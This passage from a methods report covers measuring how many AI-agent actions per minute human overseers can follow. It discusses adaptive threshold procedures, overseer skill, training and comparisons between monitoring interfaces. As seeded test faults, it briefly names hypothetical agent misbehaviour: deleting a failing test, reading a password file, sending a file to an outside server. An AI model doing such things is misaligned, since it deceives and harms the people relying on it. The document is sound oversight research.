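Psi uses some trials to estimate the slope, which a team that only wants a threshold may not need. A variant called psi-marginal still allows for uncertainty about the slope but chooses the load that most reduces uncertainty about the threshold alone.

*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) extended this approach to any number of loads, curve parameters and possible outcomes. The additional outcomes could be useful when the experimenter asks about two agents at each pause, because the estimate can use the number of correct answers (none, one or two) instead of just right or wrong. The extra question takes a few seconds, compared with 90 for another trial. Two answers from the same pause probably aren't fully independent, though, so they provide less information than answers from two separate trials.

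### How many trials these methods save

The largest savings were found in simulations. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated people making two-way choices over 60, 90 or 120 trials. With 120 trials, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as fixed levels and 1.6 times as precise as Psi. With 60 trials, it was about as precise as Psi with 120. The comparison puts fixed levels at a disadvantage, because the nine levels covered a 3,000-fold range and most of them were far from any one person's threshold. Chopin and colleagues acknowledge that a typical experiment would use more repetitions and a narrower range.

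Tests on real people are more informative because people get tired and distracted. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, ran three experiments, each with about 20 people who did the same visual task under three procedures. QUEST+ used 64 trials, the fixed-level procedure used 180 to 184, and three interleaved staircases used an average of 76 to 115. If each trial took 90 seconds, QUEST+ would take about 1.6 hours, the staircases 1.9 to 2.9, and the fixed-level procedure 4.5 to 4.6.

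The average thresholds from the three procedures did not differ significantly in any experiment, but agreement about individuals was much less consistent. Thresholds from QUEST+ and fixed levels had a correlation of 0.85 for judging the size of a disc, 0.69 for judging tilt at the edge of vision and 0.25 for judging which of two patterns appeared first. On that last task, the correlation between staircases and fixed levels was also low, at 0.46. Watching agents is probably more like the hardest of these tasks than the easiest, so 64 trials may not be enough to rank a team's overseers reliably.

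People also appeared more sensitive with QUEST+ than with fixed levels. The smallest difference they could reliably notice was 22% lower for size and 28% lower for tilt. Estimating a slope seems to take more trials than estimating a threshold. Paire and colleagues chose 64 trials because one set of simulations had found that enough for both, but they also cite Kontsevich and Tyler's finding that an accurate slope took at least 200. Running 200 trials with agents would take five hours.

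Each right or wrong answer gives little information about the overseer's threshold, which limits the precision of any method of choosing trials. The hypothetical overseer from the first section has a 79% threshold of 25.6 actions a minute on the three-way question. Even if the experimenter already knew the slope and ran all 40 trials at the most informative pace, the standard error would be about 2.3 actions a minute. The 95% margin would be about 4.5 either way, and halving it would take four times as many trials. A method can do better only by starting with good information about the overseer or by getting more information from each trial.

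### Finding a boundary for two loads

An overseer who can follow four busy agents may be able to follow eight slow ones. When two loads vary, such as the number of agents and each agent's pace, the threshold becomes a boundary between combinations the overseer can follow and combinations they can't. If only the total number of actions matters and the limit is 16 a minute, the boundary includes two agents at 8 actions a minute each, four at 4 and eight at 2.

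Testing every combination of pace and number of agents would take too long. Five paces and five numbers of agents, with 20 trials for each combination, would require 500 trials, or 12.5 hours. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues point out in *Efficient Characterization of Human Color Discrimination Thresholds Using Adaptive Sampling* that the number of trials standard methods need grows exponentially with the number of variables. They measured colour thresholds with AEPsych, an open-source package that chooses trials adaptively.

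AEPsych uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth surface from scattered observations. Here the surface is accuracy across all combinations of the two loads. The model assumes that similar combinations give similar accuracy, so an answer with four agents also helps estimate accuracy with five. The experimenter doesn't have to choose an S-shaped curve, but the experimenter or the software must set how quickly accuracy can change as each load increases.

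The software then looks for the boundary instead of trying to learn the whole surface equally well. One simple rule, called the straddle, gives each combination $x$ the score

$$-|\mu(x) - \gamma| + 1.96\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimated accuracy on a normal-curve scale, $\gamma$ is the target on the same scale, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the estimate. The next trial uses the combination with the highest score. That combination may lie on the boundary, and its estimated accuracy is still uncertain. This constructed example uses a target of 79%, or 0.81 on the normal-curve scale.

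| Combination | Estimated accuracy | μ | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents at 5 actions a minute | 99% | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.41 |
| 4 agents at 5 actions a minute | 79% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 8 agents at 2 actions a minute | 69% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.06 |

The rule chooses eight agents, even though the estimate for four is almost exactly on target, because the experimenter already knows more about four.

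*Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) compared seven such rules with trials spread evenly over the whole range. On a simulated task with two variables, all seven located the boundary significantly better than the even spread after the same number of trials, and the straddle was among the best. With eight variables, the straddle and two other rules matched the even spread or did worse, partly because they kept testing combinations at the edges of the range. Rules based on how each answer would change the whole estimated boundary worked better.

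These results don't reliably show how many trials the rules would save with human overseers. Letham and colleagues collected 1,000 trials from one of the researchers, but used them to build a model and tested the rules on answers simulated from it. Their work does show why measuring several loads takes many trials. Near a threshold of 75% accuracy, the random variation in a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as large as the range from guessing (0.5) to perfect accuracy (1).

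If a simple formula can describe the boundary, QUEST+ may need fewer trials than a Gaussian process. For example, the highest pace per agent that an overseer can follow might be

$$r = a\,n^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $a$ is the pace for one agent. If $b$ is 1, only the total pace matters. If it is 1.2, and $a$ is 16 actions a minute, the total that an overseer can follow falls from 16 with one agent to about 10.6 with eight, perhaps because they mix the agents up. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of threshold versus contrast external noise functions* used the same kind of shortcut in vision research, where measuring how thresholds changed with visual noise had often taken more than 2,000 trials.

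Adding parameters soon makes the calculation unwieldy. With 20 possible values for each parameter, four parameters give 160,000 combinations and six give 64 million. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* reports that QUEST+ does not scale well beyond four dimensions.

A staircase can also vary two loads. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) did this in *Psychlab*, a simulated laboratory for testing both AI systems and people. They kept a separate difficulty level for each variable and tried raising one or the other at random. This can find one combination near a person's limit, but a team needs several to map the boundary of what that person can follow. Running an ordinary staircase on the pace with two, four and eight agents would give three points on that boundary, and is easier to check than a Gaussian process. At 40 trials per staircase,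 all three would take three hours in total.

### Wrong assumptions

An error in the assumed slope distorts the reported threshold most when the trials cluster at a different accuracy from the one the experimenter reports. If the experimenter located the midpoint of the hypothetical overseer's curve correctly but assumed a spread of 10 instead of 5, the calculated 79% threshold would be about 21 actions a minute instead of 25.6.

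Placing trials near the target accuracy reduces this error, and psi-marginal doesn't require a fixed slope. For methods that do, assuming a shallow slope may be safer. Chopin and colleagues found less bias when they assumed a slope at the shallow end of their simulated range than when they assumed an average one. After the run, the experimenter can compare the fitted curve's predicted accuracy at light and heavy loads with the overseer's actual accuracy there, which requires some trials away from the threshold.

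A model that ignores lapses gives too much weight to errors at easy loads. In the example with three candidates, an error with only two agents is 11 times as likely for an overseer with a threshold of 4 as for one with a threshold of 12. If the model includes a 5% lapse rate, the ratio falls below 5.

Chopin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a fixed lapse rate causes no bias as long as it is within one percentage point of the true rate. Very easy trials can show whether the fixed rate is plausibly that close. *Psychophysics with children*, a study of attentional lapses, mixed 16 such trials in with 64 QUEST trials. Sixteen trials are too few to measure a lapse rate precisely, so it makes sense to combine them across overseers. The study also varied the loads that QUEST suggested by small random amounts, so that a long series of hard trials would not discourage the children. This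 variation also provides data from a wider range of loads.

When overseers raise alarms about seeded deviations, the bottom of the curve is their false-alarm rate. A method that assumes the same rate for everybody would mistake an overseer's readiness to raise alarms for skill at detecting deviations. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* addresses this by estimating where sensitivity, rather than the hit rate, reaches a stated level.

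**The prior.** In a short run, a narrow prior can outweigh the overseer's answers. Suppose the experimenter expects a threshold of 10 agents with a standard deviation of 1, and the answers alone would give 5 with a standard error of 2. If both follow normal distributions, the combined estimate is 9 agents. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead, the combined estimate is 5.2.

Chopin and colleagues used a flat prior, which gives every candidate value the same probability, and cite evidence that it produces unbiased estimates with as few as 30 trials. Even a flat prior needs limits, and the true value may lie outside them. Paire and colleagues excluded several people because the estimated spread of their curves reached the software's upper limit. An estimate at the edge of its range usually means that the range is too narrow or the person is not doing the task as intended.

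Data from earlier overseers could justify a stronger prior. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) simulated 30-trial tests in which a neural network chose the trials using results from five previous participants. When those participants were relevant, its estimates were more accurate than those of QUEST+ and psi-marginal from the second trial onwards, although the gap narrowed by the end. When they were not relevant, it did about as well as the standard methods because it included a filter for unhelpful data. A simpler check for any prior is to recalculate the final estimate with a flat one. If the threshold changes much, the estimate depends too heavily on the prior.

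All these methods can fail badly if the model only allows accuracy to change in one direction but accuracy actually rises and then falls. In Chopin and colleagues' simulations, this mistake produced typical errors of more than 4,000%. Versions that allowed for a peak brought the typical error below 5%. A team that varies the amount of detail per action should use one of these versions, or test only the range in which more detail makes the task harder.

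### Fatigue and learning during the test

The standard methods assume the threshold stays the same throughout the run. If an overseer's threshold rises with practice from 6 to 8 agents, the final estimate may be about 7. The posterior will still narrow as answers accumulate, so the estimate will look precise despite the change.

Practice trials don't always prevent this. In Paire and colleagues' experiment on judging tilt, participants became significantly more sensitive between the first and last blocks of a session lasting up to an hour, even after 64 practice trials. Sensitivity showed no such change in the easier task of judging size. Overseers new to an interface have more to learn than participants judging tilt, so they will probably improve for longer.

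Adaptive runs can also make fatigue look like an effect of load. If a run starts with easy trials, the heavy loads come later, when the overseer is more tired. Testing fixed loads in random order separates fatigue from load, because every load appears both early and late.

To check for drift, the experimenter can estimate the threshold separately from the first and second halves of the run. For one overseer, this detects only large changes. With 40 trials and the hypothetical curve used above, the two estimates would have to differ by about 9 actions a minute for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Across 20 overseers, an average difference of about 2 would be enough. The overseers need more practice before the test if the later threshold is higher, and breaks or several shorter sessions if it is lower.

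### Which procedure to use

Audiffren and Bresciani, in *Model Based or Model Free?*, note that adaptive procedures often rely on different, implicit assumptions about the psychometric function. The team should therefore choose a procedure based on how much it already knows about that function and how much time it has.

| What the team knows and needs | Procedure |
|---|---|
| The shape of the curve is unknown, or only a few loads are possible | Fixed levels, with answers pooled across overseers |
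| Accuracy falls steadily, but the slope is unknown and the team wants a method it can check by eye | Staircase |
| Earlier data give the approximate range and lapse rate, and the team needs individual thresholds | Psi-marginal or QUEST+ |
| Two loads trade off against each other | Separate staircases, QUEST+ with a formula, or a Gaussian process |

The first experiment should normally use fixed levels, because the shape of the curve for overseeing AI agents is still unknown. In an hour, at 90 seconds a trial, each overseer could answer 8 questions at each of five paces. With about thirty overseers, the team could then see whether accuracy falls steadily, how steep the average curve is and how often people make mistakes at easy loads. The team could use these results to set up a Bayesian method for testing individuals later. If it must test individuals before it has these results, a staircase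 is the safer choice, even though it may need more trials.

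## Comparing operators and measuring practice

If one overseer can follow 28 actions a minute and a colleague only 20, the first may be better at overseeing agents in general, or may simply know the codebase better. The two thresholds can't show which. "Skill" can mean at least four things here: visual tracking ability, knowledge of the agents' task, familiarity with the monitoring interface, and experience supervising agents. A team can select people for visual tracking ability, but it has to teach the others or wait for people to acquire them.

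Studies of experienced observers often measure either experience of the activity being watched or experience of watching, but not both. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, which tested people who monitor CCTV, notes that earlier researchers counted people as experienced if they had taken part in the activity on screen, such as basketball players watching basketball, or had trained on the same footage. Its own experienced group had watched CCTV before. The same distinction applies to coding agents, since success with silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment rose with self-rated Python skill but not detectably with experience of AI agents.

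### Separating four kinds of skill

An experimenter can isolate each kind of skill by changing one thing and keeping the rest of the test the same.

| Kind of skill | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Visual tracking ability | Measure it separately with moving discs, and see whether it predicts thresholds on agent traces |
| Knowledge of the task | Replay recordings from a field the overseer knows and from one they don't, on the same interface |
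| Familiarity with the interface | Let overseers practise until their thresholds level off, then switch them to a new interface |
| Experience of supervising agents | Compare people who have equal task knowledge and practice but have supervised agents for different lengths of time |

The effect of supervising experience is the hardest to isolate, because people who watch agents all day usually also know the work and the display. Newcomers and experienced overseers therefore need the same instructions, number of practice trials and feedback before the test. But equal practice doesn't make them equally familiar with the interface. After 40 trials, newcomers may still be improving quickly while experienced overseers have little left to learn, so the experimenter needs to measure thresholds repeatedly.

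The table shows constructed results for two groups, as average thresholds in actions per minute.

| Group | First session | After practice | Unfamiliar task, same interface | Familiar task, new interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced overseers | 24 | 28 | 20 | 25 |
| Newcomers | 15 | 24 | 19 | 20 |

Practice reduces the gap between the groups from 9 to 4, so more than half of the original difference came from things newcomers could learn in a few sessions. The gap is only 1 when the agents work on something neither group knows, so task knowledge probably explains most of the gap that remained after practice.

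On the new interface, the newcomers score 20 actions a minute, 5 more than in their first session on the old one. Part of their practice may have carried over, or the new interface may be easier to read. To tell which, the experimenter needs a third group, similar to the newcomers, who start on the new interface without any practice. If this group scores 15, as the newcomers did in their first session, then practice on the old interface added 5 actions a minute to the newcomers' score on the new one.

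### Does visual tracking ability matter?

A test of visual tracking ability would be convenient for selecting overseers because it is short and requires no knowledge of the job. *Basketball expertise is associated with distinct relationships among dynamic visual tracking* (Yu, Xin and Diao, 2026) reports results from such a test on 90 male basketball players, 30 each at expert, intermediate and novice level. The players tracked four of eight identical circles for five seconds and then clicked on those four. The circles started at 4 degrees of visual angle per second, and a three-correct staircase changed their speed in steps of 0.2 degrees per second.

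The players also took a spatial memory test and watched 60 clips from professional games. Each clip froze when the player with the ball had to decide whether to pass, shoot, drive or do something else. Three coaches had agreed on the best choice for every clip.

| Group | Tracking threshold (degrees per second) | Decision score (out of 100) | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.38 | 77.6 | 0.54 |
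| Intermediates | 4.82 | 68.9 | −0.11 |
| Novices | 4.45 | 60.2 | 0.17 |

Experts tracked significantly faster than both other groups, but individual speeds overlapped a lot between groups. If thresholds are normally distributed, a randomly chosen expert would track faster than a randomly chosen intermediate about 73% of the time.

Better trackers made significantly better decisions only among the experts. Among intermediates, decision scores rose with spatial memory (a correlation of 0.73). The link between tracking and decisions was significantly stronger in experts than in intermediates, but not significantly stronger than in novices. With 30 people per group, the experts' correlation between tracking and decisions could plausibly be from 0.22 to 0.75. Yu and colleagues tested everyone only once, so they can't tell whether basketball improves tracking or good trackers are more likely to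 become expert players.

The staircase may also have been too short. The article gives a stopping rule of 12 reversals and a total of 48 trials, but the earlier worked run, which used the same rule, took 40 trials to reach eight reversals. A player needed about seven speed increases, or at least 21 correct answers, to get from the starting speed to the experts' average. If the runs were too short, the estimates for good trackers would be too low, and the groups would look more alike than they are.

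Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the roles of working memory and visual attention*, found that soccer and rugby players tracked better than swimmers, rowers and runners, with no detectable difference in where they looked. Qiu, Pi and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of sports expertise level on attention in multiple object tracking*, found that 22 elite basketball players tracked three or four targets better than 20 intermediate players and 23 non-athletes, but found no difference with two targets. An experimenter who compares overseers only at a light load could therefore miss a real difference between them.

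These studies don't show that tracking ability helps people supervise a machine. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this, with 113 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself while the driver read a text on a side screen. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle. The driver had eight seconds to take over and avoid both that vehicle and two faster cars approaching in the next lane. Sixty-three drivers succeeded and 50 hit something.

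The drivers also took nine tests of attention and thinking, including one in which they tracked four of eight balls in simulated 3D. Tracking thresholds did not differ significantly between the drivers who crashed and those who didn't. Schnebelen and colleagues compared all 32,767 models they could build from 15 measures of the drivers' abilities, age and driving experience. The best model classified 71% of drivers correctly, compared with 56% for predicting that no one would crash. It used spatial memory, skill at following a ball with a mouse, annual mileage and two measures of self-control, but not the tracking threshold. Surprisingly, drivers with better self-control were more likely to crash.

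The 71% is probably too high, because the best of so many models will partly fit chance patterns in the data. Schnebelen and colleagues checked the model by shuffling the five chosen measures 10,000 times, but they don't report repeating the selection each time. The tracking result is also inconclusive, because each driver had only one critical takeover and a modest benefit from tracking ability could have been missed. The second-best model did include the tracking threshold.

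One explanation from Schnebelen and colleagues is that a tracking test first shows people the targets, while a driver who looks up from a text has to work out the situation from scratch. An overseer who returns to a dashboard after ten minutes is in much the same position. Tracking ability may matter more to someone who watches continuously.

Noticing that an agent's status has changed is also different from following moving discs. *Subdomains of executive function correlate with accuracy on a change detection task* (Norman, Conduit and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.15 between people's tracking speed and how many changes they spotted in pairs of flickering pictures. The two versions of the change test had low reliabilities (0.40 and 0.60), but correcting for that would raise the correlation only to about 0.2. An earlier study of about 250 people found correlations of 0.5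 to 0.7 between tracking and several visual tasks, including change detection, so the strength of the link seems to depend heavily on the tests.

### Training people to track moving objects

NeuroTracker, the 3D tracking test that Schnebelen and colleagues used, is also a commercial training program. Training improves NeuroTracker scores, but it helps overseers only if the gains transfer to other tasks.

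Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Effects of 3D Multiple Object Tracking Training*, randomly assigned 84 people to four groups. One group did five training sessions of about half an hour, one did three sessions, one did five sessions on a tablet, and one did no training. Everyone took the same tests before and after. All three trained groups improved on NeuroTracker by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the untrained group.

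The trained groups gained no detectable advantage on a second tracking test with flat discs, where all four groups improved by similar amounts. Without the untrained group for comparison, that improvement would have looked like a benefit of the training. Training also made no difference to a task designed to resemble a military vehicle pursuit. People watched a car drive through a housing estate, remembered its turns, counted a target sound and then picked out the route on a map. This task was new and nobody had validated it, so the lack of transfer to the second tracking test is the stronger result. The trained groups did improve on a working memory test while the untrained group didn't, but the groups had started at different levels, which may have exaggerated the gain.

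In *Can Three-Dimensional Multiple Object Tracking Training Be Used to Improve Simulated Driving*, Michaels, Chaumillon and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracking practice carries over to driving. They had planned a larger study, but the pandemic left them with 34 people. Half did ten sessions of tracking over five weeks, while the others practised a visual discrimination task and played the puzzle game *2048*. After training, the tracking group braked hardest about 48 metres from a hazard and the control group about 43 metres, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.08). If the study's nine driving measures were independent, the probability of getting at least one result this strong by chance would be about 50%.

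The wider literature on NeuroTracker is weak. *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool* (Vater, Gray and Holcombe, 2021) found 16 studies that used NeuroTracker for training, only ten of which had both a control group and a transfer test. It also reports that Jocelyn Faubert, whose research centre promotes and sells the program, co-wrote almost every published study of it. He is an author of the driving study but not of Harris and colleagues' experiment.

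Training may transfer better when it has more in common with the later task. In *Enhancing Cognition with Video Games*, people got better at multiple object tracking after practising an action game that required them to keep track of several enemies and goals at once. For overseers, the equivalent would be practice on replayed agent traces, though a team would still need to compare them with an untrained group to show that the practice helped with new recordings.

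### What experts see and miss

Experts' main advantage may come from grouping what they see into familiar patterns. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* describes an experiment in which 31 air traffic controllers at three levels of expertise judged the best landing order for aircraft on radar screens. Experts scored 4.63 on average, intermediates 4.30 and novices 3.82. Experts also looked at the aircraft sooner and spent most of their time on the aircraft and the space between them. The proposed explanation is that they had learned a standard way to solve the task, which helped them focus on relevant information and treat several items as one.

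*Cortical network modulations associated with prolonged training of the multiple object-tracking task* cites research showing that air traffic controllers also do well at tracking plain moving objects, and *Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking* cites a similar result for radar operators. Grouping familiar traffic patterns can't easily explain these results. Those jobs may attract or select good trackers, or years of practice may improve tracking in a way that a few weeks of training does not.

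An experimenter could test whether experienced developers group an agent's actions by replaying the same actions to them and to novices, in normal and scrambled order. If scrambling removes most of the experienced developers' advantage over novices, grouping probably explains that advantage.

Grouping could also hide a fault. A developer who sees ten commands as one routine bug fix may not notice that the seventh sent a file to an outside server. Psychologists use the term "inattentional blindness" for a failure to notice something in plain view. In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for signs of cancer, and only 4 noticed that some of the scans also contained a picture of a gorilla.

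None of the novices in that experiment noticed the gorilla, though, so the result doesn't show that expertise made people miss it. Experience seems to help more when the unexpected object matters to the expert's job. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* suggests that officers may notice guns more quickly because they are familiar and meaningful to them, while a gorilla has no special meaning for a radiologist. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues, however, that expertise can sometimes increase inattentional blindness.

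A fair comparison of expert and novice overseers needs two kinds of seeded deviation. Some should be faults that experts have learned from their work to expect, such as an agent deleting a failing test. Others should be unrelated to the task, such as an agent reading a password file while fixing a page layout. If experts have higher sensitivity than novices for the first kind but not the second, their higher threshold is little evidence that they would catch unfamiliar faults.

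### Practising until the threshold levels off

*A Protocol for Remote Cognitive Training Developed for Use in Clinical Populations* (Snowden, Ohlhauser and colleagues, 2023) reports how thresholds change with practice. The study followed 38 adults aged 50 or over through eight to ten NeuroTracker sessions of 60 trials each. Eighteen trained at home and 20 in a laboratory. In the laboratory group, the average threshold (in the program's own units) rose from 0.58 in the first session to 0.71 in the second, 0.84 in the fourth and 0.96 in the eighth.

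Each doubling of the number of sessions therefore added about 0.13, consistent with a logarithmic curve. Such a curve never flattens completely, so the experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as levelling off. One possible rule is to stop when the group average rises by less than 5% over three sessions, which would take about 13 sessions on this curve. With 40 agent-trace trials of 90 seconds in each session, every overseer would need about 13 hours of testing.

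In the driving study, older adults' tracking thresholds levelled off around the sixth of ten sessions, while younger adults kept improving. Overseers may well learn faster or slower than these participants. A team that can't wait for thresholds to level off can compare groups after equal practice and report how fast each is still improving.

Looking for a plateau in one person's scores is risky, because a lucky session followed by an average one can look like the end of learning. The first session is also a poor baseline. Seven of the 15 people in Snowden and colleagues' home group who gave feedback said they had been confused in the first session. Even after the threshold levels off, the team should remeasure it from time to time, since long use of agents may weaken overseers' knowledge of the work.

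### A model for repeated thresholds

Suppose 20 people each complete ten sessions. Treating the 200 thresholds as if they came from 200 different people would make the results look far more certain than they are. A mixed-effects model avoids this by separating average effects from lasting differences between individuals. A simple version is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g_i + \beta_2 \ln s_{ij} + u_i + e_{ij}$$

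$y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s threshold in test $j$, $g_i$ is 1 for experienced overseers and 0 for newcomers, and $s_{ij}$ is the session number. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average gap between the groups, and $\beta_2$ describes learning. The term $u_i$ is how far person $i$ is above or below their group's average, and $e_{ij}$ is the error in one session.

This version assumes that everyone learns at the same rate. If newcomers improve faster, the model needs a term that lets $\beta_2$ differ between groups. It can also include a separate learning rate for each person. If several people watch the same recordings, the model should include a term for each recording too. Otherwise, the effect of one unusually confusing recording could be mistaken for a difference between people.

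Snowden and colleagues used a similar model. Lasting differences between people accounted for 65% of the variation in scores before they allowed for practice and 78% afterwards. Both figures are much higher than the 36% in Clark and colleagues' shorter and coarser tracking test.

How much people differ depends heavily on who takes the test and how they take it. In the basketball study, the standard deviation of tracking speed within each group was 12% to 15% of the average. Among Norman and colleagues' 256 adults it was 42%, with speeds ranging from 0.4 to 9 pixels per frame. These adults took the test on their own computers, and the discs would move twice as fast on a screen that refreshes twice as often, so some of the spread probably came from the equipment. The staircase procedure in the basketball study may have understated the spread. For a threshold of about 24 actions a minute, these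 figures would give a standard deviation of 3 to 10 actions a minute.

### A novice, an expert and a cut-off

In this constructed example, a novice's threshold is 22.5 actions a minute and an expert's is 26, each measured with 40 trials. Even with the best choice of loads, such a run has a standard error of about 2.3 for the hypothetical overseer used earlier. The standard error of the difference between the two people is

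$$\sqrt{2.3^2 + 2.3^2} \approx 3.3$$

The expert leads by 3.5, with a 95% margin of about 6.4 either way, so the true difference could be anything from 9.9 in the expert's favour to 2.9 in the novice's. If both completed four such runs, and practice no longer changed their scores, the margin would shrink to 3.2, just below the current lead. That would take each of them four hours at 90 seconds per trial.

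The mixed-effects model would also move both estimates towards the average. Suppose true thresholds in the team have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 4. The reliability of one run is then

$$\frac{4^2}{4^2 + 2.3^2} \approx 0.75$$

The model keeps three quarters of each person's distance from the average, so its best estimates are 22.9 for the novice and 25.5 for the expert.

Comparing two people can't show whether experts in general outperform novices. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3.5, the team would need about 28 people in each group with one run each. With four runs each, it would still need about 23 per group, because most of the variation comes from real differences between people. Testing more people therefore improves a comparison between groups more than testing the same people for longer.

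Selecting individuals requires the opposite, because each person's score has to be reliable. The table shows what happens if a team accepts everyone who scores above average, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Reliability | People on the wrong side of the cut-off | Decisions that a second test would change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 30% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 14% |

With a reliability of 0.36, the test would misclassify nearly a third of the candidates, compared with half for a coin toss. Even a reliable score would be a poor basis for selection if it didn't predict how well people oversee agents, so the team should test candidates on agent traces instead of moving discs. If the team has to use a cut-off, it can retest everyone who scores within the margin of error (about 4.5 actions a minute either side of the cut-off for a 40-trial run) before accepting or rejecting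 them.

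## Comparing monitoring interfaces

An overseer who can follow 21 actions a minute in a scrolling terminal may be able to follow 26 on a dashboard with one card per agent. A better interface could help a whole team at once, while training helps only one person at a time.

Laurynas Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the institute RISE, mentions a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once. He considers this a poor interface because it doesn't show how far each agent has got or how a decision in one terminal affects work in another. He suggests learning from real-time strategy games, which let players see the whole situation and zoom in where something needs attention. The idea is plausible, but only a comparison with ordinary terminals can show whether such an interface helps people follow more agent activity.

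### A fair comparison

To compare a terminal with a dashboard, for example, the experimenter has to change the interface while keeping the agents, the people and the definition of the threshold the same.

1. Record a number of agent runs, some with seeded deviations, and divide them into two sets of similar difficulty. Live agents would behave differently each time.
2. Let every overseer practise on both interfaces.
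3. Measure every overseer's threshold on both interfaces, with a different set of recordings for each, so that nobody sees the same run twice.
4. Vary which interface and which set come first. This is called counterbalancing.
5. Use the same test questions, the same staircase rule and the same target accuracy on both interfaces.
6. Record false alarms as well as faults caught.

Counterbalancing both the order and the recordings takes four groups, with overseers assigned to them at random.

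| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terminal, set A | Dashboard, set B |
| 2 | Terminal, set B | Dashboard, set A |
| 3 | Dashboard, set A | Terminal, set B |
| 4 | Dashboard, set B | Terminal, set A |

Comparing two interfaces takes fewer people if every overseer uses both, because differences in general ability cancel out. In the constructed comparison of novices and experts, detecting an average difference of 3.5 actions a minute took about 28 people in each group. When every overseer uses both interfaces, about nine people are enough if the better interface helps everyone equally.

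The order matters because people improve with practice. If everyone used the terminal first, some of that improvement would look like a benefit of the dashboard. Counterbalancing removes this bias only if practice carries over equally in both directions, which it may not. In Long and colleagues' experiment, six of the eight developers who started with the new tool said they later applied what they had learned from it to their ordinary setup. That probably made the ordinary setup look better than it was. An experimenter can check for this by comparing only the groups' first sessions, but that comparison needs many more people.

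The test questions can also favour one interface. If the dashboard prints "testing" beside an agent's name, asking whether that agent is editing, testing or waiting mostly checks whether the overseer can read a label. Some questions should therefore concern details that the dashboard condenses or leaves out. If a language model writes the summaries on the cards, the replay should use the model's actual summaries, including any mistakes. Summaries that a researcher writes by hand show the design's potential and may overstate its current performance.

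### Why the accuracy level and false alarms matter

Which of two interfaces ranks higher can depend on the accuracy that defines the threshold, as it can for two overseers whose curves differ in steepness. In this constructed example with the three-way question, the terminal gives the same curve as before, with a midpoint of 30 actions a minute and a spread of 5. The dashboard has a midpoint of 36 and a spread of 10, so accuracy starts to fall at a lower action rate but falls more gradually.

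| Accuracy at the threshold | Terminal | Dashboard | Dashboard ÷ terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.3 | 46.6 | 1.32 |
| 79% | 25.6 | 27.2 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 20.2 | 16.4 | 0.81 |

The dashboard is 32% better for a team that can tolerate being wrong half the time and 19% worse for one that needs 90% accuracy. The experimenter should choose the accuracy level before seeing the data and, if time allows, measure at a second level to find out whether the curves differ in steepness.

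False alarms matter most when an interface draws attention to possible faults. Suppose overseers using the terminal catch 60% of seeded deviations and flag 5% of sound actions. With the dashboard, which marks unusual actions in red, they catch 75% but flag 15% of sound actions. They catch more deviations with the dashboard because they are more willing to raise an alarm, but they are slightly worse at telling faulty actions from sound ones (d′ falls from 1.90 to 1.71).

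### Reporting the result as a ratio

The clearest summary of a comparison is the ratio of the new interface's threshold to the old one's. A ratio of 1.2 means overseers can follow 20% more on the new interface, whether load is measured in actions or words per minute. The table gives hypothetical 79%-accuracy thresholds for eight overseers.

| Overseer | Terminal | Dashboard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
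| A | 18 | 25 | 1.39 |
| B | 22 | 21 | 0.95 |
| C | 25 | 33 | 1.32 |
| D | 15 | 21 | 1.40 |
| E | 28 | 30 | 1.07 |
| F | 20 | 29 | 1.45 |
| G | 24 | 26 | 1.08 |
| H | 17 | 22 | 1.29 |

To average the ratios, the analyst first takes their natural logarithms, so that doubling and halving count equally. The logarithms have a mean of 0.209 and a standard deviation of 0.154. With eight people, the 95% interval for the mean is

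$$0.209 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{0.154}{\sqrt{8}} = 0.081 \text{ to } 0.338$$

Converting back with the exponential function gives a ratio of 1.23 and an interval of 1.08 to 1.40. A full report might read: "At 79% accuracy, eight overseers followed 1.23 times as many actions a minute on the dashboard as in the terminal (95% interval 1.08 to 1.40). They flagged 6% of sound actions in the terminal and 7% on the dashboard."

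Overseer B's worse result on the dashboard is little reason to let B keep the terminal. If each threshold has a standard error of about 2.3 actions a minute, measurement error alone would give the logarithms a standard deviation of about 0.14, nearly as large as the one observed, so the dashboard may well help everyone by about the same proportion.

### Three studies of how to present a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a threshold comparison for reviewing agents' traces. It reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that lets people plan, watch and correct an agent's web browsing.

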